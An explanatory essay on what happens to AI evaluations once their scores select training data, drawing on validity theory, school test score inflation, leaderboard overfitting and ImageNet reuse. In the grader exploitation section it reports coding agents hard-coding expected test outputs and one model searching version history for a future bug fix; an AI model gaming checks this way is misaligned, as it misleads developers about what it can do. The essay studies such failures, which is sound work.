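# What happens to an evaluation once its scores start selecting training data

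## How a test score comes to select training data, and what makes a score valid

An evaluation is a procedure that assigns a score to an AI model or to something a model has produced. Evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, include exam questions with an answer key, votes by users, safety tests and grading by a second language model. Developers publish the scores to show what a model can do. They also use scores to decide what to train on next, including which answers a model should imitate, which web pages to keep and which older model should teach a newer one. A score used in this second way is a selecting score. Once a test has helped shape what it measures, a high score may no longer mean what it did before, a problem that researchers in school testing have studied for decades.

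### Benchmarks, leaderboards and post-training

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes four parts of a classic benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. Its example is MNIST, in which a model has to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The metric is the share of correct answers on the evaluation set. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so MNIST is of little use for showing which method is better.

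The format goes back to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded a good deal of AI research and wanted to know whether any of it was making progress. It adopted a scheme in which every team built its model from the same public data, and each model was scored on data the teams had not seen. Much of what follows depends on the teams not having seen the test data.

A developer builds a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it from the web. Post-training then trains it to answer questions and follow instructions. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, describes the simplest complete version of post-training in his course on the subject. The first step is instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers and their format. Next, the developer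 collects human preferences and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. The developer then uses the reward model's scores either to select better training examples or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Four routes from a score into training

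Some scores are built into post-training. Others enter it less visibly, and it helps to sort the routes by what the developer uses the score to choose.

Developers use scores to select training data most directly when they choose among a model's own outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them all, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the top answers. The book's Manning edition calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, with no standard implementation. Reinforcement learning follows the same logic without the ranking, using each answer's score to set how strongly training reinforces that answer. The scorer can also be a judge, meaning a language model instructed to grade, or a program that runs a unit test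 or counts words. Researchers call a reward from such a program a verifiable reward.

A score can also select whole models. In a later lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* (2026), Lambert tells his students that every training decision in the course relies on benchmark numbers, down to which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) a laboratory ships. He says laboratories work to raise their scores on about 50 priority evaluations and report a subset at the end. Choosing a model can also amount to choosing training data. A developer who picks a teacher, a model whose outputs become training examples for another model, is also picking the examples it will write. Similarly, the choice of a reward model determines how millions of later answers will be scored.

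Developers also filter web text, which is too plentiful and uneven to use whole, and mix it with other sources in set proportions. The Apple study *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that every such filter has a target, even if nobody has written it down, because researchers try a filter, train a model, look at the benchmarks and adjust the filter. The team behind DCLM, a large open dataset, chose its filter this way. The filter is a small classifier trained on examples of "high-quality" text, and the team chose those examples by testing candidate sets against benchmarks.

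Test scores select training data least directly when they influence which training tasks developers build. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are tasks with a way to score the attempt. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that people "take inspiration from the evals" because they want good scores on release day, so they ask what training would help. He conjectured, without offering data, that this might explain part of the gap between models' scores and their usefulness in practice. Training tasks and tests are also becoming more alike, as Lambert describes a move towards libraries that use the same environment code for both.

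### Validity belongs to a reading and a use

Whether a score remains useful once it starts selecting training data depends on what it was meant to measure. Psychologists call the ability or disposition behind a test its construct. Nobody can measure mathematical reasoning directly, as one can measure height, so we infer it from answers to particular problems. Validity is how well the evidence supports that inference.

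Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of test scores and to the actions people take on them. He rejected the everyday habit of calling a test itself valid or invalid, because validity "is not a property of the test or assessment as such". Scores depend on who sits the test and in what setting as well as on the questions, so for Messick validation is never finished.

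Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure. Anyone interpreting a score states the claim they want to make from it, lists each assumption that connects the test answers to that claim, and checks those assumptions. More ambitious claims need more support. Evidence for an interpretation does not by itself support a use based on it.

A test score needs more evidence behind it when it begins to select training data. Take a test of 500 mathematics problems. To say that a finished model solves about 60% of problems like these, we need to know that the problems are a fair sample and that the model has not seen them. To use the same test to choose among forty checkpoints, we also need to know that the differences between checkpoints are larger than the noise. If the test's grader supplies the reward in training, we also need to know that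 whatever raises the score under heavy optimization pressure raises mathematical ability too. This is much harder to show, and none of the evidence for the first claim supports it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's approach to machine learning and state three conditions under which a benchmark score estimates a model's performance on new data of the same kind. The evaluation data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Using the score to select training data puts the first condition at risk. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that some dependence is tolerable, but it widens the error margins and so requires larger tests. Even when all three conditions hold, the score supports only a claim about performance on similar items. A claim about mathematical reasoning in general needs further assumptions and evidence.

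Not everyone agrees that validity should cover how a score is used. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified, and that they call for different methods. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) similarly objects that when Messick and Kane bring in ethics and consequences, it becomes hard to say where validity is established, and the construct itself still lacks enough theory. Cizek's separation is tidier, and it may be right for a school entrance exam. It is harder to maintain when scores select training data, because that use changes the models whose scores have to be interpreted. A developer can have excellent evidence about what a score meant for last year's models and still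 not know what it means for a model trained on data the score helped select.

Education researchers had the same difficulty with rising scores. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) found traditional validation methods inadequate for gains on tests with consequences attached. The gains themselves need validating, because a test can have a good record of measuring students' level of achievement even when part of the gain in scores doesn't reflect real improvement.

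### Goodhart's law

The danger is usually called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The better-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, which Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote in *Goodhart's Law* as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

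Goodhart's law works as a warning but is too blunt as a description, because it gives no mechanism or size of effect, and some measures hold up under a good deal of pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's noise. Selection can push a system into extreme regions where the old relationship no longer holds. An intervention can break the causal link between proxy and goal. Other agents with their own aims can game the measure. This scheme covers central banks and cobra bounties as well as machine learning. For scores that select training data, it is more practical to sort the failures into four kinds by the test that would expose them: selection on chance, leakage, narrowing and grader exploitation.

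### Selection on chance

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, and every one of them would get exactly 60% right on an endless supply of questions of some kind. The benchmark has 500 questions. The standard error of a single measured accuracy is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So the expected score of the winner is 60 + 1.54 × 2.2, or about 63.4%. The developer sees a gain of 3.4 points, and there is no gain. With a hundred variants the phantom grows to about 5.5 points.

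This figure is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes independent errors. Variants of one model answer the same 500 questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess drops to about 2.4 points. When the variants differ in ability, some of the winner's lead is real, but its score is still too high on average because the developer picked it for being high.

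For Olmo 3, Lambert and his colleagues ran 14 models three times on each of a set of benchmarks and found standard deviations from 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Those figures come from repeating the same questions, so they leave out the luck of which questions the benchmark contains. For a model that always gives the same answers, that luck accounts for all 2.2 points of noise. Few benchmark builders deal with either source of noise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks for construct validity, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from that review that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

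### Leakage

Leakage means that test items, or close copies of them, have reached the training data. The model can then recall answers it was supposed to work out. Messick called the human version of this problem "construct-irrelevant easiness". His examples, which apply almost unchanged to models, are a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well and a sight-reading exercise on a piece that some players have already practiced.

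Test items can end up in training data without any intent to cheat. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team found items from well-known benchmarks in popular open training sets, including problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH in the NuminaMath collection. Selecting data by test score makes this worse. If one of twenty candidate data sources contains copies of the test, models that train on it will score better, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring source will tend to keep the contaminated one.

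### Narrowing

A test samples only part of the ability it is meant to measure, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. For most purposes, the omissions do little harm. Models that are good at the competition problems on a mathematics test are usually good at proofs and word problems too, so their score on the competition problems can be used to estimate their overall mathematical ability.

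That holds only while the abilities remain correlated. If a developer picks data and tasks because they raise the score on competition problems, the model may improve only on those problems. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same effect with two school tests whose scores correlate. Once a teacher drills the test-taking skill that both tests share, that skill no longer distinguishes pupils, and the correlation weakens. Narrowing is the least objectionable of the four failures because the improvement is real, but it is a mistake to read a gain on one part of the construct as a gain on all of it.

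### Grader exploitation

The remaining source of error is the grader. A judge model may give higher scores to longer answers, and a program that counts words will accept any words. When these scores select training data, the model learns whatever earned high scores, whether or not it deserved them.

We can use a simple model to calculate how much of a gain can be spurious in this way when nobody has set out to cheat. Suppose the score S of an answer is the sum of its quality Q and an irrelevant feature F that the grader rewards, such as length. Q and F are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4, and we measure each variable from its average. The standard deviation of S is then √(3² + 4²) = 5.

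Now keep the top 10% of answers by score. The mean of the top tenth of a normal distribution lies 1.755 standard deviations above the overall mean, so the kept answers score 1.755 × 5, or about 8.8 points, above average. The expected quality of an answer with a given score is

E[Q | S] = S × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_F²) = S × 9/25,

where σ_Q and σ_F are the two standard deviations. Of the 8.8 points, then, about 3.2 are quality. The other 5.6 are length.

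Selection raised quality by 3.2 points, which is more than one standard deviation of quality; a perfect grader would have raised it by 5.3. A developer who trains on the selected answers gets a better model, but the model is also wordier, and the developer will greatly overestimate the improvement. Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality. It is 0.6 across all the answers, which many people would accept from an automatic grader, but only about 0.29 among the selected ones. The score is therefore a poor guide to which of the selected answers is best, even though the grader hasn't changed.

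This is the simplest of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms, and they hold that it affects every inexact metric. The same formula applies if F is luck, as in cases like the ten lucky variants. Unlike luck, though, a habit of writing at length carries over to every later test. The example also leaves out that in reinforcement learning, a model can go beyond a fixed set of answers and find new ones that suit the grader even better. Lambert's lecture lists coding agents that wrote the expected test outputs directly into their programs, and one open model that, in 24% of its attempts at a software benchmark, searched the project's version history for the future change that fixed the bug.

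### Which audit finds which failure

An audit test is a second test of the same construct whose scores are not used to select training data. An auditor can make one by writing new items of the same kind, writing new kinds of items for the same construct, or keeping the items and changing the grader. The table shows what should happen to a gain in each case if nothing else changes.

| Source of the gain | Fresh items of the same kind | New kinds of item | Different grader |
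|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on chance | Falls | Falls | Holds, unless the luck was in the grading |
| Leakage | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| Narrowing | Holds | Falls | Holds |
| Grader exploitation | Holds | Mostly holds | Falls |

Real cases mix these causes, and each audit can mislead in its own way. Fresh items may be harder than the old ones, in which case every model's score drops even if the old scores weren't inflated. Evaluators can check for this by giving both sets to models that weren't selected with the original test and seeing whether their scores drop too. Rewriting the old items with new numbers is an easy way to get fresh items of similar difficulty.

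Chance and leakage can both make a selected variant score lower on fresh items than on the original test, but one can calculate in advance how large a drop to expect from chance. If the variant was chosen from ten using a 500-item test, luck could explain a drop of three points but not fifteen. After a fifteen-point drop, the obvious next step is to search the training data for the test's wording.

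New kinds of item raise the harder question of whether they still measure the same thing, which someone has to decide. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates the standard criterion with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. Their scores should agree with each other (convergent validity), and more closely than either agrees with scores on a geography or history quiz (discriminant validity). Statistics won't settle every case. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematics is a contaminant if the construct is mathematical knowledge, but part of the target if the construct is broader. A developer whose model does badly on the new items can always reply that they test something else, and will sometimes be right, so it is much better to define the construct before the results come in.

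A different grader helps only if it has different faults. Two judge models with similar training may well both give long answers higher scores than they deserve, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the scores are right. Human experts, or a program that checks the result by another method, provide a stronger check but cost more.

An audit test remains an audit only while nobody uses its results to make training decisions. If a developer dislikes the result and picks another checkpoint, the test becomes another score used for selection, and the developer needs a new audit.

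## School tests that began to steer teaching

Schools offer the longest record of what happens to a measure once people's jobs depend on it. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about how governments evaluate social programs, proposed what is now called Campbell's law. It holds that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it monitors, which in this case is schooling (quoted in Koretz and Béguin, 2010, *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*).

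One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where a school program paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. They argued that they had delivered what was agreed, a higher score on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but not once the score became the goal.

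Texarkana was plain leakage, and easy to condemn. Most of the later research concerns teachers who did nothing so crude.

### A district that took its old test again

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district. Until the spring of 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published every school's median score. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C again to 840 students in 36 schools.

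The scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national median for third-graders in spring and each tenth of a grade is one academic month. These are the figures for the median school:

| | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores dropped by about half a school year when the test changed and were back to their old level by 1990. On the old test, however, the schools were four months behind where they had been in 1986, a decline that the published results did not show. Test B had more recent and harder national norms than Test C. After the researchers adjusted for that, the median school scored 3.7 on Test C, which was the national median, and six months higher on Test B. One school scored more than three years lower on Test C than on Test B.

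The reading results are harder to interpret. Scores on Test B never recovered, so by 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. Yet its Test C score had fallen by four months. Perhaps the 1986 reading scores were already too high after years of practice with Test C, although a real decline in reading would produce the same results.

Children might score lower on a test that doesn't count because they don't try as hard. The researchers therefore gave some students a parallel form of Test B, with new items of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. Scores came within one academic month or two percentile points of the official results, which makes low motivation an unlikely explanation. The gains held on new items of the same kind but fell on a different test of the same subject, a pattern that points to narrowing. Practice from the first sitting could still have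 hidden a small loss from lower effort.

The team also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but used open-ended questions and items with several right answers. Such items are harder for everyone, so they first calibrated the new test against Test B in two other districts. Even so, students scored 15 percentile points lower on it in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant" and complains that the study by Koretz and colleagues identifies neither the district nor its tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts saw the study as politically risky, and one district dropped out weeks before testing. The complaint is fair, since nobody can go back and check the district, but it applies less to the later studies of named states.

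### How real learning can inflate a score

Koretz (2011), in *Measuring Up*, describes a hypothetical magazine publisher who wants to choose interns by the strength of their vocabularies. A typical adolescent knows far too many words for any test to cover, so the publisher tests a sample. If the applicants find out which words are on the test and learn them, they will have learned real words and will all get perfect scores. But the publisher can no longer use the scores to judge whether they know the thousands of words that weren't on the test.

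Koretz and colleagues' framework for validating score gains sorts test preparation by how it affects this inference from sample to subject. Teaching more, or teaching the whole subject better, raises both ability and the score, while cheating raises only the score. Reallocation and coaching fall between these and are harder to judge.

Reallocation means moving time and effort towards the material the test samples. Koretz and Béguin describe it with two sets of weights. If S is the test score and pᵢ is a student's performance on element i of the subject, the effective test weight of that element is

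wᵢ = ∂S/∂pᵢ,

or how much the score moves when performance on that element moves. Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the conclusion people draw from the score. An element that matters but never appears on the test has a test weight of zero and a positive inference weight.

Suppose a test covers four of a subject's ten equally important topics, and a class starts with 50% mastery of each topic. The teacher then shifts time towards the four tested topics, where mastery rises to 70%, while it slips to 45% on the other six. The test score rises by 20 points, but mastery of the whole subject rises by only 5, to 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 45 = 55%. The score on each tested topic is accurate. The error comes from treating those four topics as representative of all ten.

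Coaching makes even the score on a single topic misleading, because it exploits details of the test that don't matter to the subject. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book for a Massachusetts test whose author had noticed that questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers. The book advises students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, so they can get the question right without learning the theorem. Scoring guides lead to coaching too, and one teacher said that only what is in the rubrics gets done.

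Adults can also change the marks. On New York's high-school exit exams, graders raised the scores of 40% of the students who had fallen just short of passing (Andrews, 2016, *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*).

### Teaching to a better test

Many supporters of accountability accept that teachers will teach to the test, and argue that the test should therefore be worth teaching to. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, call this the alignment debate. If a test requires good essays and careful reasoning, preparing for it looks a lot like good instruction.

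Koretz replied in Education Week (2008) that even a well-aligned test is a small sample, like an opinion poll, and that high stakes give teachers a reason to neglect whatever it leaves out. A better test changes which material teachers favor and may well improve lessons, but it still omits most of the subject. In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005), he also recommends attainable targets, several measures and some role for professional judgment.

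Kentucky tested the argument in its 1990 school reform, which replaced multiple-choice exams with what Education Week (1995) describes as a battery of essays, physical tasks and collected classwork. The state then rewarded or sanctioned schools based largely on changes in their results.

Researchers compared those results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for schools. NAEP gives each student only part of a large pool of questions, so it covers more of a subject than a single exam paper. A 1995 panel of testing experts found that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but not at all on NAEP. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites that finding. It also lists the main audit of the Kentucky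 test, *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1999), among studies that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP.

In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers attributed their schools' initial score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

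After the early inflation, Kentucky's fourth-graders did improve in reading on NAEP between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected that the state had raised its average by excluding more students with disabilities. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded students with similar ones who had taken the state test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

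### Texas, where school averages lost their meaning

Texas tied graduation, and some educators' pay, to a test called the TAAS. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the TAAS with those on NAEP. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of color, about as much as in the rest of the country.

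The two tests also gave different measures of racial inequality. On NAEP, the reading gap between white and black fourth-graders was a full standard deviation in 1998 and had widened slightly. On the TAAS, it was about half as large and shrinking fast. The TAAS gap may have shrunk partly because the test was easy, which left students who already got nearly everything right little room to improve. Klein and colleagues also thought it plausible that schools with many poor and minority students were spending more time on TAAS drills.

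A smaller part of their study bears on rankings. In 1997, a few weeks after the TAAS, they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Among individual students, TAAS mathematics scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on an open-ended mathematics test, a little lower than one would expect. Correlations normally rise when researchers compare school averages, because individual luck cancels out. The correlation between the open-ended mathematics test and a science test rose from 0.55 to 0.78, but the correlation between TAAS mathematics and the open-ended test fell to 0.02.

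A student's TAAS score therefore still gave some indication of their skill in mathematics, but a school's average barely predicted its average on another test. Uneven test preparation could produce this result, because averaging students' scores doesn't remove differences in preparation between schools. But Klein and colleagues did not choose the 20 schools to represent the state, and they were reluctant to generalize. With so few schools, sampling error alone would allow a true correlation of up to about 0.45, though even that would be a poor basis for rewarding or punishing schools.

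### Gains that carried over to other tests

Texas pupils did improve on NAEP. Their fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the country, though the TAAS gains were larger still. Carnoy (2000) points out that Texas and North Carolina made the largest average NAEP gains of any states in the 1990s. Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein's group worked, had praised Texas for its NAEP results only months earlier. The two RAND reports, which Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* sets against each other, answer different questions. Texas could have better schools than most states and also a state test that exaggerated how fast they were improving.

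The same distinction matters for No Child Left Behind, the federal law that brought test-based accountability to every state in the 2000s. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already had such systems with states where the law introduced them, and found that the law raised NAEP scores in mathematics but not in reading. Jennings and Lauen (2016), quoted in the Nonpartisan Education Review, concluded from research on the law that it had "positive average effects" beyond the state tests, but added that these studies did not examine how far gains on state tests carried over to other measures. A NAEP gain of 5 points would be good news whether the state test rose by 5 points or by 20, but a 20-point rise would badly mislead parents and officials who relied on the state results.

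The Review criticises the research on score inflation for not controlling for differences in test content and administration. Any comparison between two tests has this weakness, but differences in content seem unlikely to explain why a gain is several times larger on one fourth-grade reading test than on another.

### Audit items inside the live test

NAEP has other limits as an audit. It covers only three grades, it isn't given every year, and students may not care how they do on it. Koretz and Béguin propose a self-monitoring assessment, which puts the audit inside the high-stakes test. Most of the questions stay the same, but a few audit items cover material that the test usually skips or present familiar material in an unfamiliar way. For example, if the usual Pythagorean theorem questions have whole-number answers, an audit item might allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't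 a whole number. Students who memorized two ratios of side lengths instead of learning the theorem should struggle with it.

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tested whether audit items could detect score inflation on New York State's mathematics tests in three grades. They already knew that the scores were inflated, because the eighth-grade average on the state test had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP average. In one trial they placed the items in a separate field test, and in another they put up to four in each student's live test. In a third, they used questions on standards that the state had only just begun to test.

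The audit items might have been harder than the ordinary ones, so the researchers could not treat a lower score on them as inflation. They looked at whether the gap between ordinary and audit items was wider where earlier research would predict more test preparation. Their main predictor was being a "bubble student", one who had scored just below the proficiency cut-off the year before and whose teachers therefore had most to gain from a few extra points. In many comparisons the gap was wider for bubble students or in poorer schools, as predicted. A number of others showed no such difference, which is less surprising given how few audit items most students saw. The method can show where inflation is concentrated, but these trials could not measure how many points of a student's score it accounts for.

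## Hidden test sets consulted again and again

Teachers could coach pupils for a state test because they knew roughly what its questions looked like. Organizers of machine-learning competitions can withhold much of that knowledge by keeping the answers secret. Contestants submit predictions, and a server compares them with the hidden answers and returns only a score. But each score reveals a little about the answers, and contestants who submit often enough can accumulate that information.

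Consider first a developer who builds k models before looking at any score. If the test has n items, drawn at random, the chance that at least one of the k measured accuracies is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

By this formula, about 13,000 items are enough to measure 1,000 models to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. A million models would need only about 22,000 items, because the required test size grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

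The formula assumes that the models don't depend on the test. Once a developer uses the first model's score to design the second, the second model partly reflects chance features of those test items, and the guarantee no longer holds. Researchers call the resulting score inflation adaptive overfitting. It is related to selection on chance, but it can grow much larger because a contestant can combine chance gains from many submissions.

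### An attack that needs only scores

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to do this, called the boosting attack. Suppose every hidden answer is a 0 or a 1. The attacker has no model and never looks at the questions.

1. Submit k lists of random zeros and ones.
2. Record the score of each list.
3. Throw away every list that got fewer than half the answers right.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

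Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 answers, of which the server used 4,000 to compute the public score. A random list gets 50% of those 4,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If the attacker starts with 1,000 random lists, about 500 survive step 3, and these average about 50.6%. Each survivor is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on each of the 4,000 questions, and a majority vote combines these small advantages. By the normal approximation, the final list should get about 61% right, while the luckiest single list out of 1,000 would get only about 52.6%.

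On the other 8,000 answers, the final list still does no better than chance. The attacker also didn't need a long exchange with the server, since only the last submission depended on feedback.

The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n test examples, so to hold it constant, an organizer has to enlarge the test in proportion to the number of submissions. Rounding the scores doesn't help much. The proof holds even when each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, about 1.6 points here, and Kaggle, the largest competition platform, rounded much more finely, to five decimal places.

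### Reporting only new records

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the scores. If a new submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, the server reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, and the contestant learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

The Ladder therefore withholds most of the feedback that the boosting attack needs. Among 1,000 random lists, only about seven would be expected to set a new record even if no margin were required, so the attacker cannot find out which of the other 993 were slightly better than chance. In the simulation, the attack gained no more against the Ladder than the luckiest of k random lists would be expected to gain.

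The general proof counts the possible histories of the server's replies. With a margin of one percentage point, the record can change at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. A list of those changes, with the round and new value of each, is enough to reconstruct every reply. There are therefore relatively few possible histories, and relatively few models that they could have led a contestant to submit, so the ordinary formula can cover all of those models at once.

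The Ladder, however, estimates only the best score so far. An organizer who wants an accurate score for every submission can improve on the naive method by adding carefully chosen noise, but Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2015 that the required test size then grows at least with √k in the worst case. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the required test size becomes 100 times as large if it grows with k, 10 times as large if it grows with √k, and only twice as large if it grows with log k.

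*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a contestant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission. It also points out that the Ladder's guarantee requires about a million test items for an error of 0.01, though the Ladder may do better in practice. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works from a single account: the attacker adds one feature at a time and notes which ones make the record jump. Hardt's later version, in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), adds a little random noise to the comparison, which mostly stops a majority-vote attack designed to beat the original.

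Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. It produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggested this was because researchers who only respond when a model clearly beats the previous best are already behaving as the Ladder would make them.

### Kaggle: 120 competitions

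Kaggle's format lets researchers check how much overfitting happens when nobody is running an attack. The platform randomly splits each test set into public and private parts, without telling contestants which items are in which. The private scores decide the winner, but contestants see only their public scores during the contest, so the private part serves as a clean audit test.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Thirty-four of the contests were scored by plain accuracy, and the largest of these had 35,247 submissions. In 33 of the 34, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. If contestants had mostly been fitting the public items, private scores would have stalled while public scores kept rising.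 In the remaining contest, the split was faulty, and the public and private items came from different distributions.

Roelofs and colleagues found somewhat larger gaps among the top 10% of submissions, which contestants had presumably tuned the most. In two of the four biggest accuracy contests, the trend differed from equal public and private scores by about one percentage point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher. A finer statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. Some overfitting probably occurred, but its effect was small. The contests with large gaps mostly had tiny test sets, including one with 90 public items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

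They left out changes in rank because when hundreds of teams have nearly the same score, a little noise can reshuffle them without any overfitting. That is sensible for measuring overfitting, but changes in rank still matter to someone who uses the leaderboard to pick a winner. In Kaggle's Higgs boson contest, which had nearly 2,000 participants, one team led the public leaderboard and finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had been adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

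### ImageNet, rebuilt from scratch

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers tuned models for years on the same validation images, which were not hidden. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set of 10,000 images, built by repeating the original procedure as closely as the researchers could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes.

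Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model in the study dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop.

Recht and colleagues split the rest into two possible causes. The models might have adapted to the old images, or the new images might be harder. A single model's score can't separate the two, but a series of models can. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if adaptation were to blame, they should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the boom in deep learning, fell by 12.5 points, against 10.7 for the best model. Across all the models, the relationship was close to a straight line:

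new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent. A gain of one point on the old test was worth slightly more than one point on the new test. The order of the models hardly changed either, though the leader slipped to third.

A further experiment supported the other explanation. Recht and colleagues made two more versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs, using images that more of the workers had recognized as examples of their class. On the version with the most recognizable images, accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and easiest versions, even though the labels were correct in every version.

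This is good evidence that adaptation didn't determine the ranking, but weaker evidence that it didn't raise the scores. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, years of reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. They could not have detected that without a second test set from the original collection, and nobody had set one aside.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Several explanations besides researchers' Ladder-like habits fit these results. Models trained in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much luck can raise the best score. Tests with many possible answers per question are also harder to attack than tests with two.

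*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which is about AI agents that do machine-learning research, discusses another explanation, from Arora and Zhang in 2021. It covers models that could be rebuilt from a short description by an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test's scores. There can't be many such models, because there aren't many short descriptions, so the ordinary formula applies to all of them together. The attacker's final list in the boosting attack has no such description, since it consists of thousands of answers extracted from the test.

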